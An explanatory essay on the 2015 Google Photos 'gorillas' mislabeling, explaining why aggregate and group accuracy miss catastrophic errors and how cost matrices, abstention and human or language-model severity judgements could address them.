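# Detecting catastrophic machine learning errors that aggregate accuracy misses

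## Why a high accuracy score can hide a catastrophic error

In June 2015 Google Photos, a month-old service that sorts pictures by content, filed photographs of two Black people under the label "gorillas". The service relied on a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Most of a classifier's mistakes are harmless, but this one repeated an old racist slur. It is a much-cited example of a catastrophic error, a misclassification that harms the people concerned and their group so gravely that even a few cases are unacceptable. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. A classifier can score very well and still make such errors, and its score will hardly change when they appear or when developers fix them.

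### What happened in June 2015

On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his pictures when he noticed that Google had begun to sort them, as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Most of the sorting was good. The software had recognized his brother's graduation, and the screenshot he later posted also showed sensible folders for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. But the software had also put concert pictures of a Black friend of his in a folder labeled "gorillas".

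Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, put the number of photos at more than 80. He writes that Alciné opened a link to pictures a friend had posted, whereas the 2015 reports describe pictures of the two of them in Alciné's own app. Alciné tweeted at the time that the app mistagged only photos with this one friend in them, so the 80 are closer to one repeated failure than to 80 separate ones. The repetition may still have mattered, since, according to Metz, Alciné might have let a single mistagged photo pass.

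Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter because he expected a public post to bring a quicker fix, as he explained in The New York Times' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015). Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network, replied within an hour and a half. He asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account and later reported that the app should no longer make folders with that label. Searches for the word could still bring up some photos in which the software had failed to recognise a face, Zunger wrote in a tweet included in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. The first fix did not work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), and Google eventually removed the tag from all photos. Alciné confirmed that the label had gone from his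 app within 15 hours.

The number of other people the app mislabeled in the same way is unknown. Mashable's *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) described the incident as apparently isolated because no other users had come forward. But the service was only a month old, and a few days without further complaints is weak evidence that the incident was isolated.

### How accuracy is computed

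A label is the name of a category, such as "dog". Given a photo, a classifier computes a probability for each of its labels and normally outputs the label with the highest probability. To evaluate the classifier, developers run it on a test set, which is a set of examples that were not used in training. They compare each output with the ground truth, which is the correct label that people have recorded for that example.

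The result goes into a table called a confusion matrix. Each row stands for what the photos really show and each column for the label that the classifier gave. A cell holds the number of photos with that combination. Correct outputs lie on the diagonal, where row and column match, and every other cell holds one particular kind of mistake. Aggregate accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of photos:

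accuracy = (n₁₁ + n₂₂ + … + n_KK) / N

Here n₁₁ is the number of photos of the first category that received the first label, K is the number of categories, and N is the total number of photos.

Take an imaginary system with four labels and a test set of 1,000,000 photos.

| What the photo shows | Labelled "person" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "gorilla" | Labelled "something else" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
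| Person | 388,000 | 40 | 10 | 11,950 | 400,000 |
| Dog | 100 | 48,500 | 5 | 1,395 | 50,000 |
| Gorilla | 2 | 3 | 970 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Something else | 9,000 | 7,400 | 70 | 532,530 | 549,000 |

The diagonal of the confusion matrix adds up to 970,000 correct predictions, so aggregate accuracy is 97%. The other cells add up to 30,000 errors. Ten of these are photos of people that the model labeled "gorilla", and all ten show Black people.

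If engineers corrected only the errors on those ten photos, the system would have 970,010 correct outputs, and its accuracy would rise from 97.000% to 97.001%. Correcting ten of the 7,400 objects labelled "dog" instead would raise accuracy by the same amount.

A gain of that size is also too small to distinguish from chance variation. If the developers drew a fresh million photos from the same source, chance alone would typically shift the score by about 0.017 percentage points (the standard error of a proportion, √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000,000)), which is 17 times the effect of the repair. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy could not tell which one still had the error.

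Popular services handle far more than a million photos, and at a rate of ten in a million, a billion photos would yield 10,000 such errors. Margaret Mitchell co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), she said that with billions of users, even a glitch that happens to one person in a billion will surface, and she called such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack".

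### Accuracy worked out group by group

One remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each group of people (disaggregated accuracy). This works very well when a system often fails one group. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru worked with Joy Buolamwini of MIT on a study of commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The existing collections of faces were mostly of light-skinned men, so Buolamwini built a new test set from portraits of members of parliament. She chose parliaments with many women, from countries at the two ends of a scale of skin tone. Metz reports error rates that a single average would have blurred: about 1% for lighter-skinned men, but for dark-skinned women about 21% with Microsoft's service and 35% with IBM's.

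Those services had only two labels, so they could mislabel a photo of a woman in only one way, and counting the errors was enough to describe them. Google Photos could mislabel a photo of a person in many ways because it had a long list of labels, specific enough to distinguish dog breeds.

Gebru drew this distinction when she discussed the gorilla case in Georgian Impact Podcast's *Facial Recognition, Demographic Analysis & More with Timnit Gebru*. She recommended breaking accuracy down by subgroup, but said that even with 99% accuracy on darker-skinned women, "the types of errors you make on that 1% is very important". In her view, it might be tolerable for software to mistake a Black person for a different person, but not to label them a "gorilla", because of the long history of racist remarks that compare Black people to apes. Alciné gave WNYC the same reason and traced the comparison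 back to the slave trade.

Breaking accuracy down by group helps little here. Suppose that 40,000 of the imaginary system's 400,000 photos of people show Black people, and that it is as accurate on those photos as on the rest.

| Photos of | Total | Correct | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "gorilla" | Labelled "something else" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 40,000 | 38,800 | 0 | 10 | 1,190 | 97% |
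| Everyone else | 360,000 | 349,200 | 40 | 0 | 10,760 | 97% |

Correcting the ten photos now raises the accuracy for Black people from 97.000% to 97.025%, which is 25 times the earlier change but still far too small for anyone to notice. Equal accuracy, a common fairness test, requires the same accuracy in every group. The system passes this test perfectly while it labels Black people as gorillas. It does slightly worse after the correction, because the groups then differ by 0.025 points.

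*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same defect. Two men and two women apply for a loan, and one man and one woman would be able to repay it. A classifier approves both men and rejects both women, so its accuracy is 50% for each sex. But it wrongly approves a man who could not repay the loan and wrongly rejects a woman who could.

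Their paper proposes a stricter test, off-diagonal equality, in which the auditor compares the groups cell by cell. Write Y for what a photo really shows, Ŷ for the label it received and A for the group. For every true category j and every wrong label k, the test requires

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = b)

for any two groups a and b. In words: among photos that really show j, the share that wrongly receives the label k must be the same in every group. This is a real improvement, since it keeps the gorilla cell apart from the thousands of dull mistakes around it. In the imaginary system the rate in that cell is 10 in 40,000, or 0.00025, for Black people and zero for everyone else.

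An auditor would probably not act on that gap. Grazioso and colleagues report only the largest gap in any cell and let the user choose how large a gap to tolerate. When they applied a related test, which covers the whole confusion matrix, to census data and student records, two of the largest gaps were about 0.33 and 0.61. A tolerance of 0.01 would look strict next to these figures, but it would still be 40 times the gap in the gorilla cell. In a real system with many labels, some harmless confusion would probably produce the largest gap anyway.

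Auditors can also lose the cell by merging labels. If they reduce the four labels to "person" and "not a person", the ten photos are counted in a total of 12,000. In experiments by Grazioso and colleagues, such merging mostly understated the gaps between groups, by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their data had three outcome categories and no rare, grave errors, so the experiments show that merging distorts an audit, but not how much it would distort an audit of a photo service.

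Even when a type of error is equally common across groups, it can do more harm to one of them. Suppose that the imaginary system also labelled 90 of the 360,000 photos of other people as gorillas. The rates would then match exactly, and off-diagonal equality would hold in that cell, but Black people would be no better off. Similar cases have occurred. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that an iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal", and that a white colleague's children had at some point received the same label. Mashable noted that the photo site Flickr tagged a Black person and a white woman as an "ape" in May 2015. In both examples the label was the same for each person, but it repeats a racist trope only when applied to a Black person. To account for that difference, someone has to specify which mistakes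 are worse, for instance in a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake.

### The dispute over the cause

Alciné asked what kind of images and people Google had used to train the system, and repeated the question in the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Two answers are on record, and they differ.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times in 2023 that the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas because Google had not put enough photos of Black people in the training data. They said the company had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release.

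Zunger had given a different explanation within two days of Alciné's post. He pointed to obscured faces and to the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) also reports him saying that people of all races had earlier been tagged "dog" for similar reasons. *ICYMI* (Rao, 2015) reproduces his tweet of 30 June, which said that until recently the system had confused white faces with dogs and seals. About two years later, he wrote in an essay that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races. On this account, the software confused people with animals in general, and one of those confusions happened to coincide with a slur. Gebru, speaking from memory on the podcast, thought the essay described equally high error rates for white people, but with less offensive errors.

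Neither side offers much evidence. Zunger was senior enough to know and had asked to see Alciné's data. But he published no screenshots or counts, he was speaking for a company under public attack, and his tweets came early, since on 1 July Google told The New York Times that it was still working out exactly how the error had happened. The former employees had less reason to protect Google. But they spoke anonymously, eight years later, and did not say how many photos of Black people the collection held or how many would have been enough.

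The two accounts may both be true, because a training set can include people of all races and still contain too few Black people. Zunger wrote that Google was working on "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", which suggests that recognition was worse for them. His remark about photos in which the software found no face is consistent with this. If the app relied on finding a face to rule out animal labels, and missed dark faces more often, it would have given those labels to Black people more often. That mechanism is a guess from one tweet, but the system probably did work less well on darker skin. The size of the difference is unknown, because neither account gives an error rate and nobody has published how often the app gave animal labels to Black people or to white people.

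Whether Google could have caught the error by counting depends on those missing rates. If the app mislabeled Black people as animals much more often than it did white people, a test set with enough Black faces might have given a warning before release, provided that someone looked at that kind of error separately. If the rates were alike, as Zunger's version implies, more balanced data and a comparison of groups would have given no warning. His version is still awkward for Google, because by his account the company knew before Alciné opened the folder that its software sometimes mislabeled people as animals. No one had considered which animal it would be worst to confuse with which people, though an engineer could have done so without any more data.

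## Whether data alone can show which errors are catastrophic

The labels in a photo collection record what each picture shows but not how bad it would be to get it wrong, so a developer who wants software to avoid the worst mistakes has to find that information elsewhere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point about the 2015 incident in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on how to keep AI systems under human control.

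### One price for every error

Russell distinguishes two uses of a classifier. It can pass probabilities to other software, for example a 70% chance that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30% chance that it is a Norwich terrier, in which case the probabilities only need to be right. It can also post a label where people will see it, which is an action with consequences. Since some labels will be wrong, the designer has to supply a loss function, which specifies how bad it is to mistake one thing for another. Russell considers it "almost certain" that Google's loss function treated all errors as equally bad, so that labelling a person as a gorilla counted no more than confusing the two terriers.

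The claim that Google used equal costs is an inference from common practice. In his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell describes equal costs as typical, but he does not claim to have seen Google's code. The inference is probably still right, because nobody has to choose equal costs deliberately. They follow algebraically from simply showing the most probable label.

Write C(i, j) for the cost of giving the label j to a photo that really shows i. These prices fill the cost matrix, which has the same rows and columns as the confusion matrix and zeros on the diagonal, because a correct label costs nothing. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives the standard rule for using one. For a photo x, the expected cost of the label j is

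Σᵢ P(Y = i | x) · C(i, j)

The expected loss for label j is the average loss from calling the photo j, weighted by the probability of each thing the photo might really show. The best label has the lowest expected loss. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − P(Y = j | x), which is lowest for the most probable label. A designer who always shows the most probable label is therefore acting as if all mistakes were equally bad.

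The right decision changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the same paper's heart disease example, a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should treat the test as positive once the probability of disease passes one third, not one half.

Weighting errors by severity also changes the evaluation. Suppose that in the previous section's imaginary photo system, each of the ten gorilla labels has a weight of 10,000 and each of the other 29,990 errors has a weight of 1. The weighted total is then 129,990. Correcting the ten labels hardly changed accuracy, but it would reduce this total by 77%.

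*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) applies such weights to a real task, in which language models decide how urgently patients in Nigerian primary care need a referral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by rating same-day referrals as more urgent than they were. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly erred by rating immediate referrals as same-day. Only the second kind of error is likely to kill a patient, but an accuracy score counts both the same.

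### When a label is worth the risk

A photo service can also leave a photo without a label. Suppose that a photo is 95% likely to show a gorilla and 5% likely to show a person. A correct tag is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs C, and no tag at all is worth 0. On average, tagging the photo as a gorilla then yields

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × C

which is positive only if C is below 19. If the harm of calling a person a gorilla is 10,000 times the benefit of a correct tag, the photo should stay untagged. At that price a tag pays only if the chance of a person is below 1 in 10,001.

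In general, the probability of being right must exceed C / (C + 1). Doctors have used the same rule for decades. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In that paper, treatment makes sense once the probability of disease exceeds harm / (harm + benefit).

The rule also works backwards. Any confidence threshold implies a price for being wrong:

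| Confidence required before tagging | Implied cost of a wrong tag, in correct tags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 |

An engineer who picks 95% because it sounds strict has decided that 19 correct gorilla tags make up for one racist insult.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the photos given a 5% chance of showing a person really do show one. Russell notes that even a safe system needs good calibration. Suppose the software reports a 1 in 20,000 chance of a person when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. At C = 10,000, the tag appears to gain 0.5 on average but actually loses 9. If the software recognises darker faces less well, as Google's probably did, its estimates could be right overall but far too low for the photos that matter most. Checking those estimates at the level of 1 in 10,000 would take tens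 of thousands of photos of Black people.

The rule also conflicts with the idea that an error can be unacceptable even in a few cases, because enough correct tags can outweigh any finite penalty. At C = 10,000, the rule still favors tagging a photo when the chance that it shows a person is 1 in 20,000. Across a million such photos, the service would label about 50 people as gorillas, and this would count as a success under the rule. A developer who disagrees has to raise the penalty until the label hardly ever appears, or stop using the label.

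### A million prices

Russell doubts that Google could have specified the loss for every possible misclassification in advance. Each ordered pair of labels needs its own value, because calling a gorilla a person is not the same mistake as calling a person a gorilla. With 1,000 labels, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs. Someone who assigned one value every ten seconds would need about 2,775 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and would probably stop paying attention long before finishing.

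Penalties computed from existing data can rank errors in the wrong order. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for extracting readable rules from data, computes them this way by default because tuning every entry by hand becomes intractable when there are many classes. It bases penalties on how common each class is, so that the method does not neglect rare ones. The imaginary photo system had 400 photos of people for every photo of a gorilla. A matrix built on that ratio could penalize missing a gorilla 400 times as heavily as labeling a person a gorilla, even though the second error is worse.

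Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, suggest weighting each mistake by how much the people who labelled the example agreed. A mistake counts heavily if the annotators nearly all agreed and lightly if they were split, which separates blunders from close calls. They found that a model with an error rate of 5% could have a weighted error rate of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes fell on ambiguous examples. But annotators would agree that a clear portrait shows a person, so labelling it a dog would get the same weight as labelling it a gorilla.

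Russell proposes treating the severity of each kind of error as uncertain. The system considers a range of plausible cost matrices and assigns a probability to each. It labels the photos that are safe to label, abstains on others by answering "don't know", and asks people for guidance.

The terriers are an easy case. If a correct tag gains 1 point, tagging at 70% confidence has a positive expected value as long as a wrong tag loses less than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If every plausible penalty for confusing two terriers lies between 0.5 and 2, the system can tag the dog without human input. Now suppose a photo is 99% likely to show a gorilla and 1% likely to show a person, and the designer thinks the penalty for a wrong tag is equally likely to be 10 or 10,000. Tagging the photo as a gorilla gains 0.89 on average if the penalty is 10 but loses about 99 if it is 10,000. The system should leave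 the photo untagged and query a person about which penalty is right.

The remedy requires asking, because uncertainty about the penalty helps only when someone can resolve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, grants that if nobody ever can, a designer can average the uncertainty away and return to a single fixed objective. In the example, the average penalty is 5,005, and a system given only that number would also leave the photo untagged. If the system can ask, there is an even chance that the answer will be 10, and it could then tag every photo of this kind, so asking is worth about 0.45 of a correct tag per photo. One answer can also fill many cells. Russell's sample question is whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal, and the answer affects every animal label in the system.

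But the range has to include the true penalty. If the designer believed that confusing a person with an animal deserved a penalty of at most 5, the system would tag the 99% photo without asking anything. The matrix also has a row for "person" and none for "Black person", although the same wrong label does far more harm to a Black person. A cautious designer would set the penalties for the whole row according to the group the error would harm most. In a photo service this does little harm, since users lose only some tags on doubtful photos. It is harder where abstaining also does harm, as in disease screening, because abstention then needs its own penalty.

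### What the photos leave out

Yonatan Zunger of Google later gave a reason why better photos would not have been enough. In his 2017 essay "Asking the Right Questions About AI", quoted in Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?*, he wrote that mistaking someone's toddler for a seal "would just be funny". Like Gebru and Alciné, he thought the gorilla label was serious because of the history of comparing Black people to apes, which "nobody thought to explain" to the system.

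Suppose two hypothetical worlds have the same photos and the same correct labels, but in one of them racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, and in the other nobody ever has. A program that computes the severity of each error from the photos and labels alone must give the same results in both worlds. Yet labeling a Black person as an ape is a catastrophe in the first world and a silly mistake in the second, so the severity of the error cannot be determined from that data. More photos of Black people might make the error rarer, but they would not show why it deserves special care.

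The argument does not depend on Zunger's motives. Nor does it excuse the company, since the history missing from the photos was available in any library. The argument covers only labelled photos. Speeches, novels, court records and newspapers would differ between the two worlds, and a system that had processed them might pick up the difference. Zunger partly conceded this when he wrote that people can be careful about racial history when they look at pictures because one mind handles both subjects, and that AI was not yet anywhere close to doing the same.

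### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953) reached a related conclusion about science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The drug hypothesis calls for much more evidence because poisoning someone is morally serious, which is not something the measurements show.

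"This photo shows a gorilla" is a hypothesis too, and the thresholds in the table above are standards of proof for it. Each threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to apply the label wrongly compared with failing to apply it when it is correct. Even the 50% threshold, which many people would regard as neutral, treats the two errors as equally bad.

A common objection, associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who held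 that decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements but decisions about what to believe do not. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but reconstructs the case for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

Neither objection applies to a photo service that labels pictures. Jeffrey's scientist can stop at a probability, and so can a classifier that only passes numbers to other software. But Google Photos labeled people's pictures, which is an action even by Levi's standard. Rudner's reply to Jeffrey also applies in practice, because someone has to decide that a reported chance of 1 in 10,000 is reliable enough to act on.

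### Language models as judges of severity

The best reply to Russell and Zunger is that language models are now trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about slavery, racism and the comparison of Black people to apes. Any leading model can generate an explanation of why labelling a Black man a gorilla is worse than confusing two terriers. A developer could also run all 999,000 pairs through a model at modest cost, so Russell's problem of scale looks much less serious than it did in 2019.

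Still, human writing contains racism as well as objections to it. Zunger's essay describes image searches from 2016 in which "three white teenagers" returned stock photography and "three black teenagers" returned local news about arrests. A model could learn either the racism or the objections from such material, so its severity judgements need testing against those of people. Researchers have run many such tests in the past two years, but they concern stereotypes, hateful posts and unsafe advice rather than confusions between photo labels, so the evidence is indirect.

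The most informative study is *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026). They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories and found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. A panel of 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models then rated, from 1 to 5, whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The average ratings of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean they put the associations in exactly the same order. That is far better than chance, but people and models would still rank many pairs of associations differently.

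The pattern of disagreement is more worrying than its size. The models gave the highest rating, where catastrophic errors belong, about a third as often as people did. They also rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. These differences are small, but models from American, European and Chinese companies shared them, so asking a second model would not correct them. Several of the underrated subjects were also ones on which the models themselves produced the most harmful stereotypes. Part of the gap may come from the panel, which was about 90% White and entirely British. With a different panel, the models might have appeared to underrate other things.

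Other studies report raw agreement, the share of cases in which a model and people reach the same verdict, and the figures look reassuring. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model matched human labels for hateful text 86% of the time. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), five models and three people judged whether outputs were harmful, and the two groups' majority verdicts matched in about 90% of 500 cases. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model that scored harm in mental-health counselling agreed with experts in 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues.

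Raw agreement has the same weakness as aggregate accuracy. If 95 of 100 items are harmless, a judge that always answers "harmless" agrees with people 95% of the time but misses all five harmful ones. Researchers therefore also compute Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for *Omni-SafetyBench*, which is good, but only 0.33 to 0.39 for *MHSafeEval*, even though its raw agreement was nearly as high.

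When models and people disagree about harm, they often disagree about how severe it is. *Omni-SafetyBench* attributes 61.5% of these disagreements to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context, and only 12.8% to plain errors by the models. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the model erred more often towards caution, calling 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. That is better for a first screening than the reverse, though the model still missed about 8% of the text that people considered hateful.

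In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models judged an answer the same way after it was translated. The models were fairly consistent on overt violence, less consistent on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and least consistent on whether an answer took account of the user's culture. On advice in regulated fields, one model gave the same safety verdict across six languages in 98.7% of comparisons, but its chance-corrected score was 0.09. Chance-corrected scores can understate consistency when nearly all verdicts are the same, so the model's true consistency probably lies between the two figures. The 98.7% figure does not prove that the model would notice a rare dangerous answer.

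In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the test closest to Zunger's concern, Chance and Chang gave eight models 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had already judged whether each use was hostile or reclaimed, as when people use a slur among themselves with pride or affection. No model reliably agreed with their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. So a model can have the history of a slur in its training text and still misjudge who is using the word and why. The gorilla label is an easier case, since hardly any context would make it acceptable. The models tested were also fairly old, GPT-4o among them, and current ones may well do better.

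Even when a model has been told how much worse one error is than another, it may not act on that information. Liu and colleagues gave four open models the records of 768 patients and told them how much worse it was to miss a future case of diabetes than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. They varied the ratio up to 20 to 1 and phrased it in three ways. A rational judge would flag more patients as missed cases became more harmful, and fewer as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing produced the correct shift in both directions. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers paraphrased it. The models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Developers can also easily avoid the problem by asking a model to rate how bad each error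 is, storing the ratings in a matrix, and doing the multiplication in ordinary code.

### Who sets the price

Even if a model matched people on every one of these tests, someone would still have to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which people it should match. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) ranked legal texts by severity by having models compare two texts at a time, much as Russell's system would ask which of two errors is worse. The rankings were quite stable between separate groups of model judges, but the researchers had told the models to weigh graphic detail first, then physical violence, sexual content, the vulnerability of the victims and finally their number. This order may suit criminal cases. Applied to photo labels, the same instructions would rank the label "gorilla" on a family picture near the bottom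 for severity, because it involves no violence, sexual content or graphic detail.

Even rewording the same hate-speech policy changed accuracy by about five percentage points in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes separate model judges for 30 demographic groups, each instructed to rate images as a member of that group would, such as a Generation X Asian woman. A developer who uses these judges gets 30 severity judgements for each image and still has to decide whose should count. A majority vote among models does not settle this either. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models agreed with each other about harmful election posts more than people did, but also that the human labels used as ground truth depended on the annotators' worldviews.

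A model that isn't told which errors are worse still makes a trade-off between them. When Liu and colleagues didn't specify which errors were worse, all four models leaned towards calling patients high risk, and they wrongly flagged between 51% and 72% of those who did not develop diabetes. A hospital that used such a model without instructions would adopt this trade-off, even if nobody at the hospital or the model's developer had decided on it.

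Using a model therefore moves the value judgement to the people who choose and instruct it and, through its default behaviour, to those who trained it. This can still be worthwhile. There are no reports that Google's engineers considered the gorilla error before release, and a model that checked every pair of labels would very probably have flagged it.

Rudner argued that scientists who make value decisions without noticing them leave part of their method uncontrolled, and that objectivity requires them to be precise about those decisions. A written cost matrix, with a named person responsible for the highest penalties, comes closer to this than a prompt that nobody reviews. The penalties can be rough estimates. For a photo with a 1% chance of showing a person, every penalty above 99 leads to the same decision, so someone who sets it at 1,000 and someone who sets it at 1,000,000 will both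 leave the photo untagged. They would disagree about the tag only with someone who sets the penalty below 99, and it would then matter a good deal whether that person belongs to the group the label insults.

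## Collecting human judgements of severity

To fill in a cost matrix, a developer needs people to judge how bad each error would be. Nobody can carefully rate all 999,000 label pairs in a 1,000-label system, so the developer starts with a shorter list of labels that could hurt or endanger someone. The developer then pairs those labels with the people who might receive them, chooses raters, settles their disagreements and records the result.

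### Listing the labels

Researchers have often relied on their own intuition to judge severity. One team counted it as stereotyping when a model wrongly labelled photos of men with "keyboard" and "mouse", and photos of women with "knife", "fork" and "spoon". In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked the public instead. In Study 1, 80 Americans, half of them men and half women, judged whether the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard photo collection, were stereotypically associated with men, women or neither. About 20 people judged each object. For 13 objects, including handbags and wine glasses (women) and ties and trucks (men), more than half of those asked reported a gender stereotype. Nobody reported one for 18 others, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards.

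A panel of 20 people is enough to correct a researcher's guess about keyboards, but it could easily miss a slur that few people know. If 3% of the population knows a slur, there is a 54% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen people will know it. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 5%.

Two substitutes for human judgements perform poorly. The first counts which objects appear with which people in the training photos. In one such count, ovens, wine glasses and potted plants in COCO were associated with men, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants associated all three with women. The count identified only 7 of the 13 stereotypes, and using it to correct a model could increase the errors that people mind. The second method measures how far apart two categories are in meaning. Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *A Crowd-AI Collaborative Duo Relational Graph Learning Framework*, point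 out that a person is closer in meaning to a gorilla than to a desk, since both are living creatures, yet people find the gorilla label more offensive.

It also helps to ask raters for their reasons. In Study 2, Wang and colleagues analysed short explanations from people who had marked an object as a stereotype. Most described mild associations, such as women often carrying handbags. But some participants marked "cow" for women and explained that it is a common insult. A researcher looking for stereotypes about housework or jobs would probably have skipped that label, although it is the same kind of error as "gorilla".

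Some dangerous errors involve inoffensive labels. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a photo of a gun fitted with an umbrella frame, which a classifier might label "umbrella". A list of hurtful labels would not catch this error, so the developer also needs a list of things that are dangerous to miss, such as weapons, tumours or pedestrians.

### Pairing labels with people

The harm from a label depends on whom it is applied to and who sees it. Wang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of error: those that reinforce a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected in a photo of a woman), those that violate one (an oven in a photo of a man) and neutral ones (a bowl in a photo of a woman).

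Study 3a tested whether seeing errors affects what people think and do. The researchers showed 600 people a mock page of photo search results on which three of the eight pictures were errors of one kind. They then measured beliefs about men and women, attitudes such as respect, pity and sexism, and how participants tagged and captioned new photos. Errors that reinforced a stereotype made no statistically significant difference. One page of results is very little exposure, and the researchers suspect that such effects build up too slowly for a survey to detect.

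The other two experiments measured people's feelings about errors. In Study 3b, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each error from 0 to 9. In Study 4, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they would feel about errors involving 60 objects from Open Images, a larger collection. The figures below are differences in points on that scale. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

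| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3b: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18* |
| Study 3b: reinforcing minus violating | 0.28* | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| Study 4: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Study 4: reinforcing minus violating | −0.04* | 0.25 | −0.34 |

In the last row, the overall average is close to zero because the results for women and men have opposite signs and nearly cancel out. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that it makes no difference whether an error reinforces or violates a stereotype.

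Wearable objects account for much of the men's result. For the 13 such objects, errors that violated a stereotype scored 0.80 points higher than errors that reinforced one. The gap was 0.94 among men and 0.69 among women. Men, in particular, minded more when software mistakenly detected lipstick on a man than on a woman.

The researchers suggest two explanations: some men feel their masculinity is threatened, or some participants are hostile to people whose appearance does not fit their gender. In either case, they argue, a developer should give these ratings less weight. If the developer took them at face value, the software would avoid the label "lipstick" on photos of men, including men who wear it, and would treat their appearance as shameful. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that reported harm cannot be the only guide to which errors a developer should fix first. An earlier draft,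 *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (2023), adds that adding up individual moral opinions can miss the surrounding social structure.

The argument is sound, but the evidence about motives is weak. The researchers did not preregister the comparison of wearable objects, and the ratings alone cannot show why men objected. The errors were also mild. Differences of about one point on a ten-point scale are useful evidence of how judgements vary between groups, but they do little to establish where catastrophic harm begins.

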